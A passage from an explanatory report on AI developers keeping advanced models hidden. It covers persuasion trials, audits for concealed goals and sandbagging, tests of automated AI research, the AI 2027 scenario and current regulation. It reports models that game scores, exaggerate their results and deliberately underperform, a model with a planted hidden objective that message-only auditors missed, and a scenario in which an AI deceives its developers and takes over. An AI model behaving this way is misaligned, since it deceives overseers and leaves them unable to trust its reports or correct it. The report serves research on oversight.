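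Kavukcuoglu's statement may not contradict the report. AI could be doing much of the work behind each new model without making the models arrive faster, if each improvement has also become harder. He also spoke several weeks later, after further releases. But he had a reason to impress customers and investors, just as a company writing a safety report has a reason to find its risks low. The October finding deserves more weight because it came with measurements.

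Anthropic does see some acceleration. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In its August risk report, the company estimated that AI had sped up its progress but not yet doubled the pace, the point at which it thinks automated research may become dangerous. It regards a doubling as an early warning of a much larger acceleration, in which a year might bring improvements equivalent to multiplying its resources by a thousand or more.

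Anthropic was less confident of this estimate than it had been in earlier reports, because its models had become too good for its most concrete tests to measure further gains. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. METR also thought AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it, a possibility Anthropic had left out of its argument.

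Even a real speed-up creates a lead only if rivals do not speed up too. A company that advanced 30% faster than everyone else would gain about three and a half months on them each year, and one that advanced twice as fast would gain a full year. The lead would compound only if the speed-up kept growing and rivals failed to match it.

No leading company had moved far ahead of the others by late 2026. In April, Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 18 months, but OpenAI was already finishing a similar one. By November, Google's new models had caught up with its competitors' at the top of industry tests. Private models may have put all three companies ahead of the public without putting any of them far ahead of the others. Each company's staff would then have exclusive access to its private models, but no one would have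 a decisive strategic advantage.

### How a fully hidden model might differ

The developers of these models disclosed at least part of what they had, so software companies could repair flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and mathematicians could check the proofs. Neither would be possible if a developer kept its model completely secret. Close competition also limited what any one company could gain from its private model, and a developer that was years ahead might behave very differently. The events of 2026 are therefore better evidence about accidents inside AI companies than about what people would do with unchallenged power.

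These cases are also poor evidence of how many models remain secret. Internal Model 1 was one of several research models that OpenAI began training in May and June without intending to release them. OpenAI described this one in detail because the model had broken into another company. Anthropic also trains many exploratory versions of its models and has described only a few. Most of the others are probably unremarkable, but outsiders can rely only on what the companies say.

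## Experiments on covert influence, hidden goals and automated research

Outsiders can run experiments on the models that AI companies release, so they don't have to rely entirely on what the companies say. These experiments can't test a hidden superintelligence, but some of the abilities that would make one useful to its holders already exist in weaker forms. Researchers have measured how well AI can change people's minds, conceal a goal from auditors and carry out AI research.

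### Persuading people openly

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders. In total, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

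| Who tried to persuade | Number | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual debater reliably did better than the AI.

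The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It replied within a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of just under 7 pence.

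Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Participants who had talked to the AI were also no more generous when they got a new chance to donate. Fading would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to change public opinion permanently, but less to someone who needed a single decision, such as a minister's signature on an order. However, the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation with a stranger, and a minister would have advisers and much more at stake.

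### Persuading people covertly

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to secret influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

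Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a broader measure of attitudes the gap was smaller, but the open conversation still had more than ten times the effect of the covert persuasion.

A distinction in Chen, Kalla and colleagues' *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) helps to explain the difference. People have to receive an argument before they can accept it, so

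average effect = share of people who receive the argument × effect on those who do

Everyone in an openly persuasive conversation receives the argument, but a covert chatbot has to wait for the user to raise the subject. A 1-point effect could mean that covert arguments worked as well as open ones but only about one user in 21 received the equivalent of a full conversation, or that every user received it but the covert version was far less convincing. A chatbot could reach more users by steering conversations towards the policy, but users would then be more likely to notice.

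A Google DeepMind study suggests that an AI model can persuade people while concealing its goal. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, 10,101 people in three countries took part, and those who talked to the Gemini model had at least five exchanges with it about public policy, money or health. In one version, the model had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone, and it still changed some participants' beliefs. These participants were already discussing the relevant subject, so the model did not have to wait for it to come up.

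People also resist persuasion more when they suspect a motive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. If the same reduction applied to the 21-point shift in the open conversation, about 15 points would remain, still far more than covert persuasion achieved.

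The forty people who secretly control a superintelligence could therefore do better by arguing openly and hiding only who was behind the argument. They could give a politician speeches written by the superintelligence, or run an apparently independent campaign with chatbots that openly take a side. A politician delivering the arguments in person would lose the speed that put AI ahead of the debaters. Openly partisan chatbots would keep that speed, but journalists and opponents could see the campaign and investigate who was paying for it.

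The trial is most discouraging for a developer that wants to slant a popular chatbot without anyone noticing. Suppose half of a country's voters oppose a policy, 40% of those opponents use the chatbot, and it raises those users' support for the policy by one point. Overall support would rise by 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points, which would decide only a very close vote. A superintelligence might write better arguments, but it would still have to wait for people to bring up the subject or risk being noticed by raising it first.

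Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that any campaign or intelligence agency can already use highly persuasive models, yet he finds no evidence that these models are changing politics. This supports the view that reaching people is harder than convincing them. It is weaker evidence about attempts to persuade a few powerful people in private, which would not show up in opinion polls and which none of these trials tested.

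### Finding a concealed goal

A developer could also gain influence by building a secret loyalty into models that governments and armies use, if nobody found it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well auditors could find a concealed goal in a model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the software that scores answers during training, with the concealed goal of doing whatever it believed that software would reward. It learned, for example, that the software supposedly favoured recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

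Four teams that knew nothing about this goal tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the goal. They searched the data for suspicious documents, prompted the model to behave in revealing ways and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

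This is weak statistical evidence that access made the difference. If access had not mattered, the one team that failed would still have had a one-in-four chance of being the team with the least access. But the successful teams relied on material that the fourth team didn't have, which makes access the most likely explanation.

Most outsiders are in the fourth team's position. An army that bought a model might insist on having its weights, but it would probably not get the training data. Even if it did, a dishonest developer could have removed the incriminating documents first. In the experiment, Anthropic gave the auditors the real data because it wanted them to have a fair chance. Real auditors could take longer and use stronger AI, but a superintelligence that designed a secret loyalty could anticipate their methods. Ordinary safety tests have repeatedly failed to reveal hidden behaviour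 that researchers planted in models.

A related experiment dealt with hidden ability, which matters more if a developer wants regulators to think its best system is unremarkable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Models that imitated a weaker model fooled auditors who looked only at their answers.

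Training the models on correct answers restored the hidden ability. It sometimes also improved models that hadn't hidden any ability, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had. A regulator may not need that proof, since it mainly wants to know what the system can do. But it could use this method only on a model it knew about, and only if the developer let it retrain the model.

Some outside evaluators now get more access than customers do. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received a version with reduced safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve what METR published. This arrangement could reveal a great deal about a model, but only if the developer chose to submit it.

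### Choosing experiments

How fast a private lead could grow depends on how much of AI research can be automated. Tests in 2026 gave seemingly contradictory results, with AI beating human experts in one and failing badly in two others.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models could choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They set eight problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model being tested described each experiment, and the same second AI always wrote and ran the code. This kept programming skill from affecting the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

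Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so about 17 hours of computing could typically get it as far as 40 hours got them. The comparison used only eight problems, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final results improved much more slowly than their efficiency. The quality of those results doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature, and none contained a new component. But the same was true of the human experts' submissions, so 40 hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to invent much.

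TasteVal also gives the models feedback on how well they are doing, which is often missing in real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance.

### Inventing methods and answering open questions

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a new way of improving a trained model (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the models' results with a recent method developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

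GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% if one generously ignores how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, then wrote reports that exaggerated their success. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still did not match it. The test compared the models with only one human invention, and a different one might have been easier to match.

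In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished research papers. The model had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its submissions as they would for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one submission scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

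The AI agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments, but they showed poor judgment. In one project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In both projects, the agent abandoned promising ideas after small, unconvincing tests. AI reviewers repeatedly warned about many of the problems that human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by making more modest claims. They also left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

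The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. They released the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others could check their interpretation. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the failures recurred.

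### Why the results differ

The three tests used different models, but that explains only part of the disagreement. Opus 4.8, which produced both rejected papers, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, so it was nearly as efficient as the best human experts at choosing experiments. The same model could do well when researchers gave it a fixed problem and a score to improve, but badly when it had to decide what counted as a good answer.

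Other results fit this pattern. Anthropic reports an experiment in which nine AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one's supervision, a problem where an automatic test could measure success. They recovered 97% of the possible improvement in five days, for about $18,000. Two Anthropic researchers had recovered 23% in seven days by adjusting existing methods. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to speed up the training of a small model, some did well, but none found a fundamentally new method. AI's recent mathematical discoveries required real originality, but they came in a field where a computer can check a proof.

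Nobody knows how much of the work at a leading AI company resembles TasteVal and how much resembles the two rejected projects. Kirgis and colleagues accept that companies might make rapid progress without automating open-ended research, if improving measurable scores is enough. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents' weakness at such research as an unresolved bottleneck, and adds that other bottlenecks may appear only once AI has removed the current ones.

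### How fast a private lead could grow

A simple formula shows why the difference matters. If AI makes a share *p* of research time go *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of research time that AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI makes that share 2.3 times faster | If AI makes it 10 times faster | Upper limit, however fast AI makes it |
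|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 2.0 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Anyone can buy access to Opus 5.5, so its 2.3-fold advantage over human experts does not put one company ahead of another. A company's private lead depends on how much better its unreleased models are than those on sale.

If TasteVal's recent trend applies to a company's internal model that is six months ahead of the public ones, that model would be about four times as efficient at choosing experiments. The quality of its final results would be only about a third better, because quality improves more slowly. The efficiency figure matters most to a company that is short of computing power, while the quality figure is a better guide for one limited by the quality of its best ideas.

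Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an economic model of AI research to see whether progress could sustain itself. For most plausible values it could, but only if AI ran every experiment and the company spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could sustain itself only under more favourable assumptions. Adding the same trend to a separate forecasting model from the AI Futures Project moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

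The failures that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues found would especially slow a secret project. If AI needs people to choose worthwhile questions and recognise dead ends, the company has to tell good researchers the secret, and any of them might reveal it. If AI exaggerates its results, people also have to check them. Leaders who dismissed their researchers too early could wrongly believe they were ahead.

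Outsiders may be underestimating the models that companies use internally. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they note that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research. Epoch AI's poor result for Fable 5 may therefore be weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff can do with a less restricted version. Such limits are a sensible precaution against misuse, but they make it harder for the public to judge how far ahead a developer is.

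### Extrapolating to far stronger systems

By definition, a superintelligence could do almost anything that present models can do. It might also succeed where they fail, so their failures are a less reliable guide to its abilities than their successes. Some failures come from weaknesses that a superintelligence would presumably not share, such as settling on a bad idea too soon. Other limits lie outside the models, since people forget arguments and seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and experiments take time however well they are designed.

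A much more capable system could still get around some of these practical limits by predicting the results of experiments instead of running them. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well current models can do this by asking them to predict scores from earlier experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best accuracy that random variation would allow. If the current trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

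Trends are unreliable even over short periods, though. In December 2025, a forecaster extrapolating from the previous two years would have expected models to become, over the next ten months, about 60% more efficient at choosing experiments. At the pace that followed, they would have become about ten times as efficient. A hidden system could have gone through several such changes before anyone outside the developer measured it.

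Measurement also becomes harder as models improve. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. In the audit of the concealed goal, the researchers could tell which teams had succeeded because they had given the model that goal themselves. If auditors examined a superintelligence and found nothing wrong, neither they nor its developer could check the result in this way.

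## Scenario exercises, forecasts and opinion surveys

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but people can write scenarios about how a developer might hide one, forecast what would follow and survey the public about what it wants. Writing a scenario month by month tests whether the story is coherent, because the writer has to decide who knows about the system, who could stop it and why they don't. An argument that seemed plausible in outline may fail at one of these points. But a detailed scenario is usually unlikely to happen in full. If it has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the chance that all of them happen is about 12%.

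A forecast is a statement of somebody's beliefs, and we can trust it more if that person has been right about similar questions. But nobody has a track record of predicting what happens after a superintelligence appears. A survey measures attitudes, which can influence what governments do but can't show whether a secret system would be dangerous.

### Who knows what in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research, and different groups learn about them at different times.

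| Month in 2027 | Model | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on better algorithms | 200 staff, 50 US officials and Chinese spies |
| February | Agent-2 | China's leaders, who have it stolen |
| May | An early version of Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | The president and his advisers |
| July | Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version | The public |
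| August | Agent-3 | America's closest intelligence allies, who get limited access |
| September | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | People inside the project |
| October | Agent-4 | The public, through a leak |

In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland assign 140 of the 200 staff who know about Agent-2 to making the models more capable and only ten to alignment. OpenBrain cites the models' dangerous skill at AI research as a reason not to tell the public about them. Because the models are best at research, the public falls further behind.

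OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it interprets this as covering only deployment outside the company, so Britain stays uninformed.

Agent-4 remains secret for only about a month, but by then its copies are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so four weeks of secrecy hide about four years of progress. This is an extreme case of the growing gap that a fixed release lag can produce.

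### How the leak changes the story

In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo in which OpenBrain's safety researchers warn that Agent-4 may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House responds by setting up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project, so the company's leaders no longer decide alone. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes.

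If the committee continues, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own goals. Officials come to depend on the successor's advice, and the public gets access to it in mid-2028. It makes a deal, disguised as a peace treaty, with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI they build together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. By then the whole world has known about superintelligence for years and only its real goals are still hidden, so announcing its existence was not enough to prevent the disaster.

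In *AI 2027*, if the committee slows down, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times the expertise it had before. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the model down. OpenBrain then builds models whose reasoning people can read. It has a superintelligence by April 2028, and the president announces it in May.

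A committee of between ten and twenty executives and officials controls this superintelligence. Each member can read the others' conversations with it, which makes it hard for one to plot against the rest. The committee gives both parties equal access to its advice during the presidential election, partly because members fear that one of their own would otherwise alert the public. Voters have only a vague idea of the committee, and the scenario leaves open whether it ever gives up its power. Nobody dies in this ending, but it could still be a catastrophe if judged by lock-in or the loss of self-government.

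The leak helps only because it comes after the researchers have found evidence and before a superintelligence exists. In May, the project had sidelined or fired people sympathetic to AI safety for fear that they would talk. If it had done this more thoroughly, the memo might never have reached a newspaper. The scenario shows how a leak could matter, but not that one would come in time. Outsiders catch what insiders miss in the scenario, but this isn't evidence for Kokotajlo's view that they would do so in reality, because he helped write it.

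### Criticisms and revisions

Kokotajlo and his co-authors first wrote the ending in which everyone dies, because it seemed the most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending as a more hopeful alternative, and they concede it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They do not recommend either course.

Much of the criticism concerns the dates. The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected in 2025 that the forecast behind the scenario relied on an accelerating trend for which there was little evidence. The length of programming tasks that AI could handle had recently been doubling about every four months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, so the trend would reach tasks of any length by then, whatever length it started from.

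The forecasters have since changed their dates in both directions. In April 2025 they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. In July 2025 they pushed back their forecast for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. By the summer, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

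Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write *AI 2027*, credits the scenario with predicting the rapid spread of programming agents in early 2026. It also correctly predicted that companies would use stronger models internally than they sold. It was less accurate about secrecy, because OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about such models in 2026, though often late or incompletely. The scenario may have affected what people do. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions have read it, including the US vice president, JD Vance.

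Narayanan expects AI to take decades to transform the economy. This conflicts most with the later chapters, in which factories produce a million robots a month, and less with the chapters about secrecy, which mostly take place inside one company and a few government offices.

Another way to deal with uncertainty is to write several scenarios. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five, each with two possible endings. They are sorted by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. Comparing them makes it easier to see which conclusions depend on a single dominant developer, but the number of endings does not indicate how likely each one is.

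### What games can test

Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, companies and sometimes AI systems. These exercises can reveal moves that a lone writer would miss, because the players want different things.

*Intelligence Rising* is a game in which players lead states and technology companies that are developing advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. Races between the players were often destabilising. Players reached international agreements but found it hard to make them robust, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. The organisers were observing their own game, so these findings may partly reflect the rules they wrote.

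Games are an especially poor test of deep secrecy. Players in a game about superintelligence already suspect that a rival may be building one, whereas real officials might not consider the possibility. The organisers also have to decide how likely a spy is to succeed, how soon a leak occurs and whether people believe it, and the result can depend more on those choices than on how the world works. For example, if the rules give each secret a one-in-three chance of leaking every turn, only about 9% of secrets will survive six turns, whatever the players do.

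### Kokotajlo's odds for a secret project

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guessed how a secret project would turn out. He listed five ways a system could be misaligned, numbered 1 to 5, and added a category for full alignment. But he gave percentages for seven types, numbered 0 to 6: 35, 15, 15, 5, 5, 5 and 15. These add up to 95.

His list has no type 0 or type 6, so readers have to guess which number belongs to which outcome, and there are at least three ways to match them.

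| Outcome | If type 0 means fully aligned | If type 6 means fully aligned | If every label is one too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has the wrong goals | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Its goals are right but would not survive a change in circumstances | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| It has a subtly different version of the intended goals | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| It has the intended goals, but they have disastrous side effects | 5% | 5% | 5% |
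| It does what its makers want, but reflects their selfishness or recklessness | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| It is fully aligned | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| Percentage with no matching outcome | 15% | 35% | 15% |

The chance of full alignment could be anywhere from 5% to 35%, so a single figure would be misleading. The chance that the system faithfully reflects its makers' vices is 5% in all three versions. Somebody could also misuse a system in one of the other categories, so this 5% is not his estimate of the risk that a few people seize power.

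Kokotajlo said it was very difficult to put numbers on these outcomes. He also gave no matching estimates for an open project, which would be needed to work out how much of the danger came from secrecy.

### The chance that somebody seizes power

Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, told Filan in 2025 that he would put the chance of such a coup in the United States at 10%, but called the figure "very made up". He thought it likely that only a few companies would develop superintelligence and that their leaders would want more influence. He was less sure that any of them would do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, or that it would work. An army would use hundreds of different AI systems, and a plotter might not be able to control them all.

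He suggested that two of the necessary steps might each have a 40% chance, for a 16% chance of both. As he talked, he wondered whether 10% was too low, since either a company or a president could carry out the coup. If each had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one successful coup would be 19%. His estimate includes presidents who openly command loyal AI, so it does not measure the danger from a hidden system.

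AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI itself does not take over. If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover were only 25%, the overall chance of a chief executive becoming dictator this way would be 0.5% to 5%. A low overall figure can therefore mean that the forecaster expects a different disaster first.

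Other writers rank the danger without giving a probability. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, places it among the world's most pressing problems while acknowledging great uncertainty about its scale.

### Open and closed routes to superintelligence

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040 and to make almost all AI research public. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

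The group also compared this plan with several alternatives. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the group's estimates. Lifland estimated how well each plan would work, and the last column gives the range of opinion among five of the scenario's authors.

| Plan | Time from automated programming to an AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
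|---|---|---|---|---|
| International slowdown with open research | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage of China's projects, with the extra time spent on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Slowdown through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Leading developer gives up part of its lead for safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

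Lifland is unsure of the exact figures but confident that the international slowdown is substantially better than the sabotage, lead-burning and racing plans. His estimates give some support to Bostrom's argument for a lead, since he gives a developer that spends part of its lead on safety a 15-point better chance of avoiding takeover than one that races.

The open plan does better still, but it also allows about six years for the dangerous period instead of one. So we can't tell how much of its 47-point advantage over a race comes from openness and how much from extra time. A fairer comparison would be between a public project and a hidden one that moved at the same speed.

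The difference between Lifland's two outcome columns implies about a 15% chance that, in a race, people avoid an AI takeover but still don't get a great future. Rule by a small group could account for some of that 15%, as could war or other failures.

A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* objected that it left out the obvious possibility that the US government might take over the AI companies. A takeover would put any hidden system under the control of a state that already has secrecy laws and an army.

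### What surveys have measured

Expert opinion about secrecy is scarce. In a small set of interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, half of the 20 AI researchers expected companies to keep research-capable models internal. Even if those 20 had been a random sample, the true share among all such researchers could plausibly have been anywhere from 27% to 73%. The researchers were also predicting what companies would do rather than judging whether they should.

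Polls show widespread public concern about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

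Concern about AI doesn't determine a person's opinion about concealment. Somebody who thinks AI is developing too fast might want companies to disclose their best systems so that the government could stop them. Another person with the same worry might prefer secrecy, for fear that an announcement would make China hurry. People who like AI could also disagree about disclosure.

A survey of public opinion on secrecy would have to describe a choice in which both options have drawbacks. It could ask whether a company that had built a superintelligence should announce it immediately, even if rivals then cut corners to catch up, or keep it secret for six months while working on safety. It could then ask whether people would change their answer if an elected committee knew about the system during those six months, and whether they would trust the company to decide for itself.

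## Decisions that depend on the answer

Legislators, officials and AI companies are already deciding what developers may do with models the public cannot see. Most have weaker systems in mind, but their rules would also apply to a secret superintelligence. The right rules depend on whether a developer's secret lead in AI is dangerous and, if so, why.

### Whether to release a dangerous model

A developer whose model could help criminals break into banks can sell it to everyone, offer it to selected customers or let only its own staff use it. Keeping it inside makes sense if the main danger is misuse by strangers, but makes matters worse if the main danger is what a few insiders could do with an advantage nobody else has. Offering it to selected customers is a compromise that lets banks repair their systems before criminals get the model and lets more outsiders learn what it can do.

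In 2026 the US government worried mostly about people outside the AI companies using their models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, reports that the Commerce Department used an export-control order in mid-June to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials approved each one. Measures like these keep a model from customers but can leave the developer's own staff free to use it.

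AI companies disagree about how much power the government should have over their models. Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which support models that anyone can download, warn that early restrictions would leave the market to a few companies with closed models. Nvidia would also sell more chips if more companies ran their own models.

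In September, Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If that power covered only releases, it would not apply to a superintelligence that its developer never meant to release.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duties concerning internal use | Who receives the information |
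|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a policy that covers internal use, and summarise any assessment of its catastrophic risks | A state emergency office, in confidence |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same | A new office in the state's financial regulator, in confidence |
| EU AI Act | In force for the largest models since August 2025 | Disputed if the developer never puts the model on the market | The European Commission |
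| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Assess risks throughout a model's life, and report before selling it | The European Commission |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, but developers choose whether to take part | None | Federal agencies |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year have the strictest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. But they have to publish a report on a particular model only when they make it available to a third party, and giving an outside evaluator access doesn't count.

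A large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public has no right to see these summaries. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late changes to the bill removed risk assessments of internal models from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

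New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register and name their main owners. A new state office can add reporting requirements, so it might be able to make companies declare their unreleased models without a new law. It has already set quarterly deadlines for summaries of internal risks, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

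The EU AI Act is harder to interpret. It applies to general-purpose models that developers place on the European market, with extra duties for those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But the preamble also states that the relevant duties should always apply to models posing systemic risk. The Act separately exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore call its hidden system a research project, and the Commission could reply that a model doing most of a company's work is already in service. Companies that sign the code of practice promise to assess risks during development, but they only have to give the Commission a full report before putting a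 model on the market.

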